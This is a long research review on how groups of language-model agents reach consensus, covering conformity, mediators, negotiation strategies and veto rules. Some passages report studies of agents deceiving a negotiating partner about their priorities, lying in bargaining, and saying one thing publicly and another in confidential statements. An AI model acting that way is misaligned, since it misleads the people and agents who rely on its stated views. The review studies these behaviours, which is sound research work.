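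For each topic, Sela ran 25 debates in which every agent used the same small model, Mistral-7B, and 35 in which the seven evaluators used seven different models of similar size. Sela's measure of agreement can be converted into the average number of evaluators that favoured the most popular policy:

| Topic | One model | Seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 5.6 of 7 | 4.5 of 7 |
| Housing | 4.5 of 7 | 3.4 of 7 |

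Mixing the models also changed which policy won. With only copies of Mistral-7B, public housing won 23 of the 25 housing debates. With seven different models, rent control won 15 debates, public housing 12 and deregulation 3, and 5 were tied. Much of the agreement among the Mistral-7B copies probably came from that model's leanings rather than the merits of public housing.

Sela suggests a second cause, "debate capture", in which the stronger side's arguments win over agents that are supposed to hold minority values. The main experiment gives only indirect evidence of this. The evaluators never saw one another's rankings, and they didn't rank anything themselves until they had read the debate, so we can't tell whether an evaluator abandoned a position or never had one.

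In some designs that Sela tried and dropped, evaluators read one another's criticisms and reconsidered. They tended to switch to whichever policy nobody had criticised, often one that none of them had originally supported. Even a single relevant counter-argument could make them switch. When they reread only their own reasoning, none changed its vote in ten runs. Sela concludes that models of this size either keep a position or give it up entirely. This is probably less true of current frontier models.

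The case for mixing models is good but weaker than these results suggest. Sela gave each model the role that suited it best in earlier tests, which may partly explain why the mixed groups disagreed more. Some of the extra disagreement was also unreliable. A stronger model judged whether each evaluator's reasoning followed from its assigned value. Among pairs of values that ought to conflict, both evaluators met this test in only 55% of cases on child welfare and 45% on housing.

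Pitre and colleagues also found that, in discussions that ended in a wrong answer, same-model groups had fewer communication problems than mixed groups but more often failed to correct a mistake, perhaps because their members had the same blind spots. Minorities faced the most pressure on moral questions, which in this test had an accepted answer. Agents in the minority had the right answer but lost in 28.8% of those debates, and they persuaded the group in only 1.9%. Across all tasks, the figures were 13.5% and 5.8%.

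Under a unanimity rule, mixing models will probably cause more deadlocks, since fewer agents will agree by default. Mixing may still be worthwhile if the designer wants each agent's consent to mean that the proposal is acceptable from its assigned point of view.

### Agents agree more often than people

In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) compared groups of agents with 100 groups of people. The task was a well-known logic puzzle in which people see four cards and a rule, and choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. Shao created one agent for each person and gave it that person's pre-discussion answer as its starting belief. In the main experiment, the agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in either its ordinary chat mode or its reasoning mode.

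The human agreement rate depends heavily on how one counts the people who never posted a message, about a fifth of the total. The fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which everyone spoke. In that comparison, 51.1% of the human groups ended with identical answers, as did 85.2% of the agent groups in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode.

Shao also ran the agents without letting them see one another's messages. In chat mode, all members gave the same answer in 31% of groups, compared with 87% when they could see the messages. Seeing the messages also raised the share of groups that agreed on a wrong answer from 4.7% to 32%. In reasoning mode, 91% of groups agreed even without communication. Agreement in chat mode therefore came mostly from agents influencing one another, while agents in reasoning mode mostly reached the same answer independently.

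When Shao replaced the familiar letters and numbers on the cards with words, 98.7% of the groups in reasoning mode still agreed. But 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer, so unanimity among these agents was very poor evidence that they were right.

This may not extend to disputes about values. Shao also replayed a classroom discussion of the ethics of using AI in hiring, which had no right answer, and the agents held on to their starting opinions more than the students did. With only five groups and 20 students, this result shows little by itself, but it is a reason to doubt that agents agree too readily on every kind of question.

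### What agents say in public and in private

An agent might also go along with a group without changing its view. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026), groups of 20 agents discussed a rule or social norm, such as a neighbourhood's plan to phase out petrol-powered leaf blowers. In their prompts, 16 agents received private reasons to oppose it, and the other four received private reasons to support it. The opponents were also told that most people seemed to be in favour, and were asked to share their thoughts "while fitting in".

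YS tested eight models on 100 such scenarios. Depending on the model, 64–94% of the opponents said nothing critical in public. Without the lines about other people's support and about fitting in, 52–92% still said nothing critical. YS then had one agent announce that it had serious concerns and ask whether it was the only one. This raised open opposition by more than 30 percentage points in 48% of scenarios with GPT-4o and in 0–26% with the other seven models.

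The silence also led opponents of the rule to underestimate how many agents shared their view. After the discussion, YS asked opponents running on three of the models what share of the group privately opposed the rule. The average guesses ranged from 42% to 66%, although the prompts had instructed 80% of the group to oppose it.

These results probably overstate how much agents conform without being told to. A neutral statement counted as conformity. The shorter prompt still described who had endorsed the rule, and YS had designed those descriptions to put social pressure on dissenters. YS also asked agents for their own views only before the discussion, so some opponents may really have changed their minds.

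Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, asked agents in every round for a public answer and, separately, for a private one that nobody else would see. In their main task, five agents chose the stronger of two job candidates over three rounds. The evidence that all five had seen favoured the weaker candidate, and they could find the right answer only by pooling what each knew privately.

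Mansuri and colleagues measured three rates:

- The withholding rate, c, is how often an agent publicly gives the majority's answer when its previous private answer was different.
- The internalisation rate, a, is how often the agent's private answer has also moved to the majority's in those cases.
- The net correction rate, γ, is how much more often agents facing disagreement move from a wrong answer to a right one than the reverse.

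In one mathematical model, agents withhold dissent a fraction c of the time. A small minority with the right answer loses members at a rate of c × a per round and gains them at a rate of (1 − c) × γ, so it grows only if c is below γ / (γ + a). If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the minority will disappear if agents withhold dissent more than about 55% of the time.

The nine models tested broadly fitted this prediction. Discussion improved accuracy less in groups that were further above their critical value. Agents withheld more when told to value the group's cohesion and less when told to answer honestly.

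Mansuri and colleagues then controlled what four of the models said in public. Replacing every public answer with the majority's almost eliminated the benefit of discussion. Publishing the agents' private answers helped only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the four. The other three, which included Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in private as in public. When these newer models went along with the majority, their private answers usually changed too, either because the evidence persuaded them or because they also conformed in private.

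The critical value has no equivalent in a budget dispute, because γ depends on knowing the right answer. Researchers could still measure how often agents with different values withhold dissent and how often their private answers change.

### Why the jurors did not give way

It may seem strange that agents conform so readily in these studies when 17 of the 18 simulated juries described earlier ended without a verdict. The experiments differed in several ways, and researchers have tested only some of them:

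| Difference | Dilemma debates | Juries | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned votes | None | 11–1 in two of the three conditions | Without them, five of six juries still hung |
| Personas | None | Detailed, with some jurors closed to argument | Not tested in the juries |
| Models | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and others | GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout | Models differed within both experiments, but none appeared in both |
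| Number of verdicts | Five | Two | Not tested |
| Format | Parallel or in turn | In turn | Speaking in turn made agreement more common in the dilemma debates |
| Group size | Two or three | Twelve | Not tested |

Assigned votes can't fully explain why the juries failed to agree. The format doesn't explain it either, since the jurors spoke in turn, which should have made agreement easier. The difference between models is harder to judge. Ersoz found the Llama jurors more flexible than the GPT-4o jurors, but nearly all the Llama juries still failed to agree.

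The personas are probably the most important difference. If GPT-4.1's estimates from the dilemma debates applied to a jury split 11–1, the other 11 votes from the previous round would multiply the odds of the majority's verdict by 1.30^11, or about 18. The holdout's inertia would multiply the odds of its own verdict by only 8.31, so it would be more likely than not to switch at the next vote. The holdouts in GPT-4o's juries didn't switch. Although the estimates come from a different model and much smaller groups, the comparison suggests that something besides ordinary inertia kept the holdouts from switching. More directly, Shao found that telling agents to stay in role lowered full agreement from 98.7% to 81.7% in chat mode, but explaining the juries would take a much larger effect.

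The number of possible verdicts may also have mattered. When Claude and Gemini debated, Claude's most common change was from blaming the other party to blaming both, while Gemini's was from blaming the author to blaming both. Each could move to a middle verdict, which a juror choosing between guilty and not guilty can't do. Running the juries again without personas, and then with a third possible verdict, would test both explanations.

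### How a unanimity rule can hide disagreement

A unanimity rule can leave less disagreement on the record than a majority rule. Suppose the library closes until the agents agree on a budget. The reserve agent aims for $20,000 in reserve, but its prompt allows it to accept less to keep the library open. It votes yes on a budget that reserves $10,000, and the managers see a 3–0 vote. If two of the three votes were enough, it could vote no without closing the library, and the managers would see a 2–1 vote.

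Prompting agents to cooperate or to value consensus gives them a reason to accept a proposal they would otherwise oppose, even if the default outcome is harmless. A unanimity rule may add to this pressure, because a single refusal stops the whole group. That is an inference about incentives, since no experiment in this section compared different thresholds.

Private ballots before and after the discussion would reveal much of what the vote conceals. Before the agents talk, the program asks each of them to rank the options, including the default. After the binding vote, it asks again and promises that the answer will be neither shown nor counted. The ballots should ask what the agent prefers and not just what it would accept, because an agent that only wants to avoid the default would truthfully answer "accept" in private too. The results could then be read like this:

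| Private ballot before | Public vote | Private ballot after | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers something else | Accepts | Prefers something else | It still disagrees but gave way |
| Prefers something else | Accepts | Prefers the proposal | Persuasion, conformity or chance |
| Prefers the proposal | Accepts | Prefers the proposal | It agreed from the start |
| Prefers the proposal | Accepts | Prefers something else | The discussion raised doubts that it did not act on |

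Two control groups would help separate persuasion, conformity and chance. In one, agents would fill in both ballots without any discussion, to show how often they change their answers at random. In the other, they would read the arguments without learning how many agents supported each option. If agents changed position less often in the second group than in a normal discussion, some of the changes in the normal discussion were probably due to conformity.

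Both ballots should use the same prompt as the discussion. Gemini blamed the other party in about 27% of the Reddit dilemmas when it judged them alone, but in about 51% in the opening round of a debate, before it had read anyone else's verdict. A designer who compared its solo answers with its final votes would have attributed this effect of the prompt to the discussion.

The private question should also be asked in a separate request. Mansuri and colleagues found that asking for public and private answers in one reply changed how often the private answers appeared to change. Even a separate answer doesn't directly show what a model believes, because the wording of the question can affect it. The ballots will also be less reliable if they can change the outcome. If the reserve agent knows that an objection on the second ballot will reopen the budget, it has a reason to object even when it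 is satisfied.

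## Changing the proposal until every agent accepts it

A group can amend a proposal without any agent giving up its priorities. Suppose the library's reserve agent refuses a budget with $15,000 in reserve. The repairs agent could offer to move any repair money left over in September into the reserve. The reserve agent might accept this without changing its mind about anything, and the managers would get a budget that leaves the library better prepared for a bad year.

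### A mediator that rewrites the proposal

Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, tested this kind of amendment on moral dilemmas. Each debate had three agents running on the same model. One represented the person with the formal power to decide, one the person most affected, and one a third party. In a dilemma about an engineer of self-driving cars, for example, one agent spoke for a future pedestrian. GPT-4o-mini acted as mediator. The debate had five rounds:

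1. Each agent writes a first-person account of the dilemma. It names the people affected, follows the consequences of each option at least two steps ahead, says what is uncertain, and commits to an action.
2. The agents rebut one another.
3. Each agent restates its position.
4. The mediator combines the three positions into one proposal, called a synthesis. Each agent answers "accept", "accept with modification" or "reject".
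5. The mediator writes a new proposal that addresses all the requested modifications. Each agent votes to accept or reject it, with no third option.

Cooper and Velásquez planned 100 debates, with five dilemmas debated ten times each by GPT-4o, an old model, and by GPT-5.4-nano, a small one. They also tried two simpler designs without the last two rounds:

| Design | Full consensus |
|---|---|
| Agents debate and choose from a fixed list of actions | 6% |
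| Agents debate and may propose their own actions | 9% |
| Agents respond to the mediator's synthesis | 0% |
| Agents vote yes or no on the revised proposal | 95.1% |

Agents that could propose their own actions did so in 73% of their final statements, but they rarely settled on a common plan without help. The mediator could build a coherent synthesis in 82% of debates.

The 0% rate of full consensus overstates the disagreement. No agent rejected a synthesis, but each wanted a different change, so none of the debates counted as full consensus. The revised proposals then addressed an average of 2.98 of the three requests, which suggests that most of the requests were compatible.

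### The debates that never reached the final vote

The 95.1% is 78 of the 82 debates that reached the final vote. In the other 18 of the 100 debates, ten with GPT-5.4-nano and eight with GPT-4o, the mediator produced no synthesis, and Cooper and Velásquez left them out of the rate. If all 18 count as failures, the success rate is 78%. Some may not have needed a synthesis, since about nine debates in the open design ended in agreement without one. If all nine were among the 18 and count as successes, the rate would be 87%.

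A better mediator might have brought many of the ten debates without a synthesis to agreement. When Cooper and Velásquez had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mediate GPT-5.4-nano's statements instead, all 50 debates reached the final vote and 44 (88%) ended in full consensus, compared with 36 of 50 (72%) under the original mediator. They conclude that the choice of mediator made no detectable difference, but they put the original mediator's rate at 90% (36 of 40) by leaving out the ten debates without a synthesis. Six of those ten were about how a hospital should allocate a resource, and all ten debates on that dilemma ended in agreement when Claude mediated.

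A replication used 30 everyday dilemmas, each debated once by GPT-5.4-nano and once by Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 22 of the 60 debates, the agents agreed before they needed a revised proposal. The other 38 went to the final vote, which was unanimous in 35. Cooper and Velásquez report 100% "combined convergence", but a unanimity rule would have passed only 57 of the 60, or 95%.

In the original experiment, four of the 246 final votes were rejections, each in a different debate. Three came from the senior colleague of a whistleblower at a drug company, and one from the future pedestrian. Cooper and Velásquez explain that meeting another agent's request had harmed what these agents were there to protect. They see the rejections as objections that no combined proposal could meet, and suggest passing them to a person.

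The results with Claude as mediator make this less certain. Failed debates fell from three to two on the whistleblower dilemma but rose from one to four on the self-driving car dilemma. Whether an agent rejects a proposal seems to depend partly on how the mediator writes it.

At the same rate of rejection, 12 agents voting independently would all accept a proposal about 82% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because the mediator would have to fit 12 sets of requests into one proposal.

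### Better proposals or fewer options?

Cooper and Velásquez conclude that agents revise their positions when the mediator addresses their objections. But between the last two rounds, the mediator improved the proposal and the agents also lost the option "accept with modification". An agent that still wanted a change had to choose between yes and no. Since no agent had rejected even the first synthesis, many might have voted yes on that too if given only those two choices.

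Other experiments show that removing a middle option can make a model look more decided than it is. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy. When the models could also answer "depends" or "equal preference", they did so in 48–100% of comparisons, depending on the model. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o seemed to value people's lives differently by nationality when the scale had no neutral answer, and that adding one could produce very different results. However, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that in tests of social bias, a neutral option rarely shifted models' preferences by more than five percentage points.

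It is also unclear whether a forced choice pushes models towards yes. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models play survey respondents and judge 210 statements about values. The models supported 74.5% of the statements on a scale from 0 to 10, but only 60.7% when they had to answer yes or no. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts. The models favoured "no" when answering yes-or-no questions in English, usually even when "no" meant agreeing with the statement.

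These results count against the forced-choice explanation, but the models in both studies are old and answered alone. In a group's final vote, conformity or a reluctance to block could still lead an agent to vote yes.

Further debates by Cooper and Velásquez show that agents can still refuse in the final vote. They kept the same five rounds, with Claude as mediator, and varied only the agents' prompt. Each prompt had 60 debates:

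| Agents' prompt | Full consensus in the final vote | Debates left in rejection |
|---|---|---|
| First-person account | 52% | 8% |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 63% | 17% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, rewritten automatically to cover more people and uncertainties | 32% | 35% |

Agents with the rewritten prompt cast 38 votes to reject, while agents with the first-person prompt cast five out of 126. So agents don't always accept a proposal when given a yes-or-no ballot. The 52% is also less discouraging than it seems, because 18 of the 60 debates apparently held no final vote (the 126 votes account for only 42 debates).

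The missing control is a yes-or-no vote on the first synthesis. Adding a three-option vote on the revised proposal would complete the comparison:

| Proposal | Accept, accept with modification or reject | Accept or reject |
|---|---|---|
| First synthesis | 0% full consensus | Not tested |
| Revised proposal | Not tested | 95.1% full consensus |

If the first synthesis also won about 95% of yes-or-no votes, the amendments did little to produce agreement, whereas a result of only 30% would mean they did a lot. The three-option vote on the revised proposal would show whether the agents were satisfied or would have kept asking for changes. The yes-or-no test would need only 246 more votes, because the 82 syntheses already exist. Those votes would preferably come from fresh copies of the agents that have not already asked for changes.

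A third test would check whether agents respond to the amendments or to hearing that the mediator has listened. The mediator would reword the synthesis without making the requested changes and present it as a revision. If agents accepted the reworded version as often as the real revision, the content of the amendments would not explain their votes.

Agents could also compare the first and revised proposals without knowing which is which, so that the process wouldn't rely on their willingness to say no. People make a similar comparison with the Habermas Machine, a mediator described in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026). It drafts several group statements from people's written opinions, and they vote for the one they prefer. They then criticise the winning statement, and the system drafts new versions for another vote.

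### Conceding no faster than the others

Agents can also reach a compromise without a mediator, by making offers that are gradually worse for themselves. Each agent risks conceding while the others wait. A negotiation strategy called MiCRO, short for "minimal concession in reply to new offers", avoids this by making each concession depend on the other agents' concessions. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) extends the strategy from two agents to three or more. The agents are ordinary programs, not language models, and each can rank every possible deal.

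An agent using MiCRO follows these rules:

1. Before the negotiation, it lists all possible deals from best to worst for itself.
2. On its turn, it counts how many different deals each agent has offered. If it has offered no more than any other agent, it is ready to concede, which means offering the next deal on its list. Otherwise it repeats one of its earlier offers.
3. It accepts another agent's offer if that offer is at least as good for it as the worst deal it is currently willing to propose.
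4. It never offers or accepts a deal that is worse for it than no agreement.

Under the second rule, an agent waits for whichever agent has conceded least. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues considered having it match the agent that has conceded most, but then two agents could keep conceding in response to each other while a stubborn third waited, and the result might suit only the third. Matching the average number of concessions has a similar weakness.

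Waiting for the slowest agent can cause a deadlock even when everyone is willing to compromise. Suppose the library's agents can choose from three budgets:

- no reserve, with $50,000 each for opening hours and repairs;
- a small reserve of $20,000, with $40,000 each for hours and repairs;
- a large reserve of $40,000, with $30,000 each for hours and repairs.

The hours and repairs agents both prefer no reserve, then a small one, then a large one. The reserve agent has the opposite ranking. All three prefer any of these budgets to no agreement. The table shows what happens under two ways of counting concessions, with the totals for hours, repairs and reserve in parentheses:

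| Turn | Agent | Only proposals count | Acceptances count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hours | Proposes no reserve (1, 0, 0) | Proposes no reserve (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | Repairs | Accepts (1, 0, 0) | Accepts (1, 1, 0) |
| 3 | Reserve | Proposes a large reserve (1, 0, 1) | Proposes a large reserve (1, 1, 1) |
| 4 | Hours | Repeats no reserve (1, 0, 1) | Proposes a small reserve (2, 1, 1) |
| 5 | Repairs | Accepts again (1, 0, 1) | Accepts (2, 2, 1) |
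| 6 | Reserve | Repeats a large reserve (1, 0, 1) | Accepts (2, 2, 2) |

If only proposals count, the repairs agent's count stays at zero because it keeps accepting its favourite budget and never has to propose one. The hours and reserve agents have each made one proposal, so they wait for the repairs agent to make one. The last three turns then repeat until the round cap.

Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues removed this deadlock by also counting each different deal that an agent accepts. This makes sense because accepting a deal commits an agent to it as much as proposing it does. In the example, the repairs agent's first acceptance brings its total to one. The hours agent can then offer the small reserve, which the other two accept.

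They tested the repaired strategy against the winners of an international negotiation competition for programs in 2015, 2017 and 2018. Every possible group of three, including groups with repeated strategies, negotiated in ten scenarios. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Strategy | Average score | Average score when a deal was reached | Share of negotiations that reached a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
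| MiCRO | 81.4 | 87.5 | 92.6% |
| AgreeableAgent (2018 winner) | 80.5 | 81.7 | 98.3% |
| PonPoko (2017 winner) | 79.6 | 88.1 | 89.6% |
| Atlas3 (2015 winner) | 75.8 | 76.5 | 99.0% |

MiCRO scored highest, although its lead over AgreeableAgent may be due to chance. Atlas3 scored lowest even though it almost always reached a deal, so a high rate of agreement isn't enough to make a strategy good for the agent using it.

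Three MiCRO agents together averaged 83.7 each, and none could have scored higher by switching to another of the four strategies. Three Atlas3 agents averaged slightly more, 85.1, but one of them could have scored 99.5 by switching to AgreeableAgent. Agents that concede easily therefore do well together but are easy to exploit.

Counting acceptances does not help if an agent really won't concede. When a PonPoko agent, which bargains hard, replaced one of three MiCRO agents, it scored only 61.5 and the two remaining MiCRO agents scored 63.1 each. More of these negotiations probably failed, because MiCRO agents stop conceding when any other agent stops.

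An agent with strict values could have the same effect without bargaining hard. Suppose the reserve agent can accept only two of many possible budgets. After proposing both, it has nothing left to concede, and the other agents stop after their third proposal. If the best budget that everyone could accept is fifth on the other agents' lists, they never reach it. MiCRO can therefore deadlock even when an acceptable deal exists.

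Using MiCRO with language models would raise another problem, because MiCRO counts concessions without measuring their size. If agents could write any offer, one could propose $60,000 for opening hours, then $59,900, then $59,800, and receive larger concessions in return. A fixed list of distinct budgets would limit this.

### When there is nothing to trade

Amendments work best when agents care most about different things. If one agent mainly wants Sunday opening and another mainly wants a new roof, one budget may cover both. If two agents are dividing a fixed sum and care about nothing else, one can gain only at the other's expense. When the ranges they will accept don't overlap, no split will satisfy them both, although adding a second issue might.

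Some things can't be divided. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) includes a dilemma in which a hospital has one ventilator and two critically ill patients, a young parent and an elderly scientist. An amendment could assign the ventilator by lottery, which both sides might consider fair, but one patient would still go without it.

Agents with opposed values can still agree. Anantaprayoon and colleagues gave two copies of Qwen3-14B opposing priorities, such as low cost and high quality, and up to seven turns to agree on a plan. The copies agreed in about 91% of negotiations at the start of training and 97% by the end. The training gave no reward for negotiations that ended without agreement. Another model decided whether the two had agreed, and it was instructed to look for a concrete plan but tolerate continuing discussion of minor details.

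### Agreeing on vague wording

A mediator can also produce agreement by leaving out whatever the agents disagree about. All three library agents might accept a budget with "a prudent reserve", but the managers still wouldn't know how much to put aside. *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for teaching people to find consensus, gives the example "the wage should be fair", which can win wide support because it is ambiguous. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, observes that people on different sides agree more easily on abstract statements than on concrete ones.

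A plan can sound specific and still avoid the conflict. In another dilemma from Anantaprayoon and colleagues, a client tells a therapist about a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. One agent prioritized confidentiality and the other justice for the prisoner. The trained model recommended guiding the client towards a voluntary confession. This satisfies both agents if the client confesses, but if the client refuses, the therapist still faces the original dilemma.

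Quick agreement can also lead to worse plans. Anantaprayoon and colleagues trained another copy of the model towards the same general goal but without practice in negotiating. It reached agreement in about 1.7 rounds, while the untrained model took 2.1. But when another model compared how well the two resolved the conflict, it chose the faster copy's plans only about 40% of the time. Many of the faster copy's plans were impractical. Anantaprayoon and colleagues warn that fast agreement may mean premature compromise.

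Vagueness could also explain some of the consensus that Cooper and Velásquez found, since a mediator can address a request by mentioning it without granting it. One way to check would be to ask each agent separately what the adopted proposal requires, such as how much of the reserve the library's managers may spend if the roof fails in March. If the answers differ, the agents have agreed on the proposal's wording but not on what to do.

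### Exaggerated objections

Amending a proposal after every objection rewards agents that hold out or overstate what they need.

In the project games by Sarker and colleagues, acceptable proposals usually failed because agents held out. One agent rejected a proposal in round 8 of 15, saying it was "way too early to settle". In groups with two hard bargainers and no trust ratings, honest parties made some proposals that met every honest party's minimum. Only 9% of these passed with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 11% with Grok 4.1 Fast. When these groups reached a deal, they took more than 12 rounds on average.

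Cooper and Velásquez allowed only one revision, so an agent couldn't improve the proposal by rejecting it in the final vote. It could still have exaggerated when it asked for modifications in the previous round. Their agents had no scores to maximise, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often agents with something to gain would exaggerate.

Agents can also mislead others about their priorities. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) gives an example in which two countries negotiate over a river. Country A cares most about irrigation and little about hydropower, while Country B cares most about hydropower. Following instructions to deceive, A convinced B that hydropower was A's main concern, and A got the better result. An agent that does this can give up something it barely wants and present it as a major concession.

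This kind of deception is hard to catch by looking for lies. The conversation scored only 0.2 on a measure based on false statements, but 0.72 on a measure of how wrong B's beliefs had become.

Agents seem to lie more when they have less to trade. In the bargaining tests in *PieArena* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23.3% in negotiations over several issues and 50.4% in negotiations over one. For o4-mini-high, the rates were 6.4% and 46.8%. A likely reason is that an agent negotiating only over a price has little to argue with except claims the other side can't check, such as its costs or rival offers.

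A mediator that takes every objection at face value rewards exaggeration. Suppose three agents want reserves of $10,000, $12,000 and $20,000, and the mediator proposes the average, $14,000. If the third agent claims to want $32,000, the average rises to $18,000, which is closer to what it really wants. In simulations from *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025), a mediator helped groups reach compromises in fewer rounds and kept the texts close to what members wanted, but the members reported their preferences honestly.

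Proposing the middle figure would remove this incentive, because it stays at $12,000 whether the third agent asks for $20,000 or $32,000. But under a unanimity rule the third agent can block it, so the mediator has to offer more without knowing how much of the objection is real.

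## Limits on which objections may block

A group that can't tell how serious an objection is can let every agent keep the right to block but restrict when agents may use it. Human groups that decide by consensus have tried many restrictions. Some require a member who blocks to suggest an alternative. Some allow blocks only on major decisions, or only a handful of times in a person's life. Others require objections from at least two people to block a proposal, which is the same as lowering the threshold for approval by one vote.

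A lifetime limit does little to restrain an agent that a developer can copy or restart, but a limit per project could still be useful. If the library's reserve agent could block only two budgets a year, it would have a reason to let a slightly low reserve pass and save its blocks for budgets that conflict with its instructions. The limit would prevent a saboteur from blocking a third budget, but it would also prevent an honest agent from doing so if the first three all broke its requirements.

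### Standing aside

Another way to reduce blocking is to give agents a milder way to disagree. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees open-source software projects, has a scale of votes from −1 to +1. On a change to code, −1 is a veto. A vote of −0 means that the voter would rather not make the change but won't get in the way, and −0.9 expresses strong dislike without blocking. There is even a vote, −0.5, for people who dislike an idea but "can't find any rational justification" for the feeling. (The Foundation recommends whole numbers for votes on code, so a member standing aside there would normally vote 0.)

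A code change usually needs three +1 votes and no vetoes. Without a minimum number of +1 votes, a proposal could pass even if everyone stood aside.

*Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) analyses rules of this form mathematically. Each voter can consent, dissent or veto, and a reform passes if at least k voters consent and nobody vetoes. In the paper's example, three voters consider a reform that is equally likely to be good or bad, and each has a private signal that is right two thirds of the time. Some voters may prefer the status quo whatever the evidence. They veto under any rule that lets them, so such rules can produce different outcomes only when all three voters want to adopt good reforms and reject bad ones.

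Under ordinary unanimity, a voter with a negative signal sometimes consents against its own evidence, like the jurors described earlier. With a third option and k = 2, it can dissent honestly without stopping the reform. The reform then passes exactly when at least two signals favour it. Solving the example gives the better choice 74% of the time, the most that three such signals allow, compared with 65% under unanimity. (Bouton and colleagues write that voters decide rightly "about 88% of the time" under unanimity, which appears to be 65% as a share of that 74%.)

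This is a strong argument for a third option, because no voter gives up its veto to get the improvement. But the improvement depends on how voters use the option, since the model has a second equilibrium in which nobody dissents and the rule works just like unanimity. *Unanimous rules in the laboratory* (2016), an experiment by the same three economists, found that people made better decisions under majority rule with a veto. The advantage should be smaller for agents that can reliably share their evidence before they vote.

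We know less about how language models would use the option to stand aside. The nearest test is the ballot in Cooper and Velásquez's debates that offered "accept with modification", which nearly every agent chose. If those votes had counted as standing aside, nothing would have been blocked, but a requirement for two plain acceptances would have rejected almost every proposal. A designer who adds a middle option therefore has to decide how many agents can choose it before the proposal fails.

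### What counts as a reason to block

Under the Apache rules, a veto on a code change has no effect unless it comes with a technical justification, such as a security hole or slower performance. No one can overrule a justified veto. Members can't veto the release of a finished package, since releases need only three votes in favour and more votes for than against.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, limits objections by changing how it asks for them. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) describes a chair who asks whether everyone is OK with format A, then asks the same about format B. Several people object to A and even more object to B, so the chair concludes that the group is deadlocked. Resnick recommends asking instead, "Can anyone not live with choice A?", and then asking for reasons. People who merely prefer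 B should stay silent, and the group can examine the remaining objections.

Some activist groups use a stricter test, under which a member may block a proposal only if it conflicts with the group's basic purpose or could be disastrous for the group. This test requires a shared purpose. The library's managers could write one for their agents, requiring the library to open at least 40 hours a week, keep the building safe, and be able to pay its staff through a bad year. The reserve agent could then block a budget by showing that the staff would go unpaid, but not by saying that it would prefer a larger reserve.

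Two systems for AI agents use weaker limits. In *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), a design for a shared knowledge base, a new entry is accepted if no established agent objects within a few hours. An objection needs a reason tag and sends the entry to a vote, so no agent can block an entry alone. In *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026), a discussion ends if all remaining objections are "non-fatal". It can also end if a majority supports one option or one option scores well above the rest, so a fatal objection doesn't necessarily block a decision. Neither paper shows that its limits on objections work. Johnson's simulation left out the discussion and the limits on repeated disputes, and Prakash measured the quality of the final answers rather than the handling of objections.

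### Answered objections and withdrawn objections

An objection is answered when the group has examined it and given a reason for changing the proposal or leaving it alone. It is withdrawn when the objector stops pressing it. These often happen together, but either can happen without the other:

| | The objector withdraws | The objector persists |
|---|---|---|
| The group has answered the objection | Everyone can live with the result | Rough consensus |
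| The group has not answered it | The objector gave up or made a trade | The objection stands |

Unlike a unanimity rule, the IETF's "rough consensus" lets a group proceed despite a persistent objection if it has answered the objection. Resnick writes that the group must address every issue but need not accommodate it. For example, suppose an engineer objects that protocol X is clumsier than protocol Y. The others agree, but they have working code similar to X and consider an untested protocol too risky. If the chair judges that the group has really considered the point, the group can go ahead even though the engineer still objects. The chair has to explain why, and the engineer can appeal.

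Sometimes an objector gives up because arguing is tiring, or two people each agree to ignore the flaw in the other's proposal. Resnick doesn't count either as consensus, because the flaws are still there. The group has to deal with a serious technical issue even if the person who raised it has left.

Counting supporters can therefore wrongly suggest that a group has consensus, or that it lacks it. Suppose 100 people support a protocol and five warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus. If instead five experts have answered a colleague's objection, and the colleague recruits 100 co-workers who repeat it without adding anything, the chair can still find rough consensus for the experts' choice. This protection against repeated objections could matter more for AI agents than for people, since a developer can easily make 100 copies of an objector.

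Resnick presents these as principles for discussion and concedes that many IETF practices fall short of them. The principles also depend heavily on the chair's technical judgement.

An AI agent may withdraw an objection that the others haven't answered. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents discuss a promotion, a political endorsement or the submission of a scientific paper. At every turn, each agent gave a public statement and a confidential one that the other would never see. When the prompt gave only the basic roles, the first agent took different sides in the two statements about 3% of the time. When the prompt added that it owed the other agent a favour or would soon depend on that agent, the rate rose to about 40%. With these additions, the rate averaged 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

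These were two-agent conversations with no unanimity rule. The result differs from that of the hiring task described earlier, in which newer models mostly gave the same answers in public and in private, probably because these prompts gave the agents something to lose by disagreeing openly. A group that presses its last holdout to give way could put that agent in a similar position. The program should therefore keep a withdrawn objection on its list until someone has recorded an answer to it.

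### Four rules for the same six proposals

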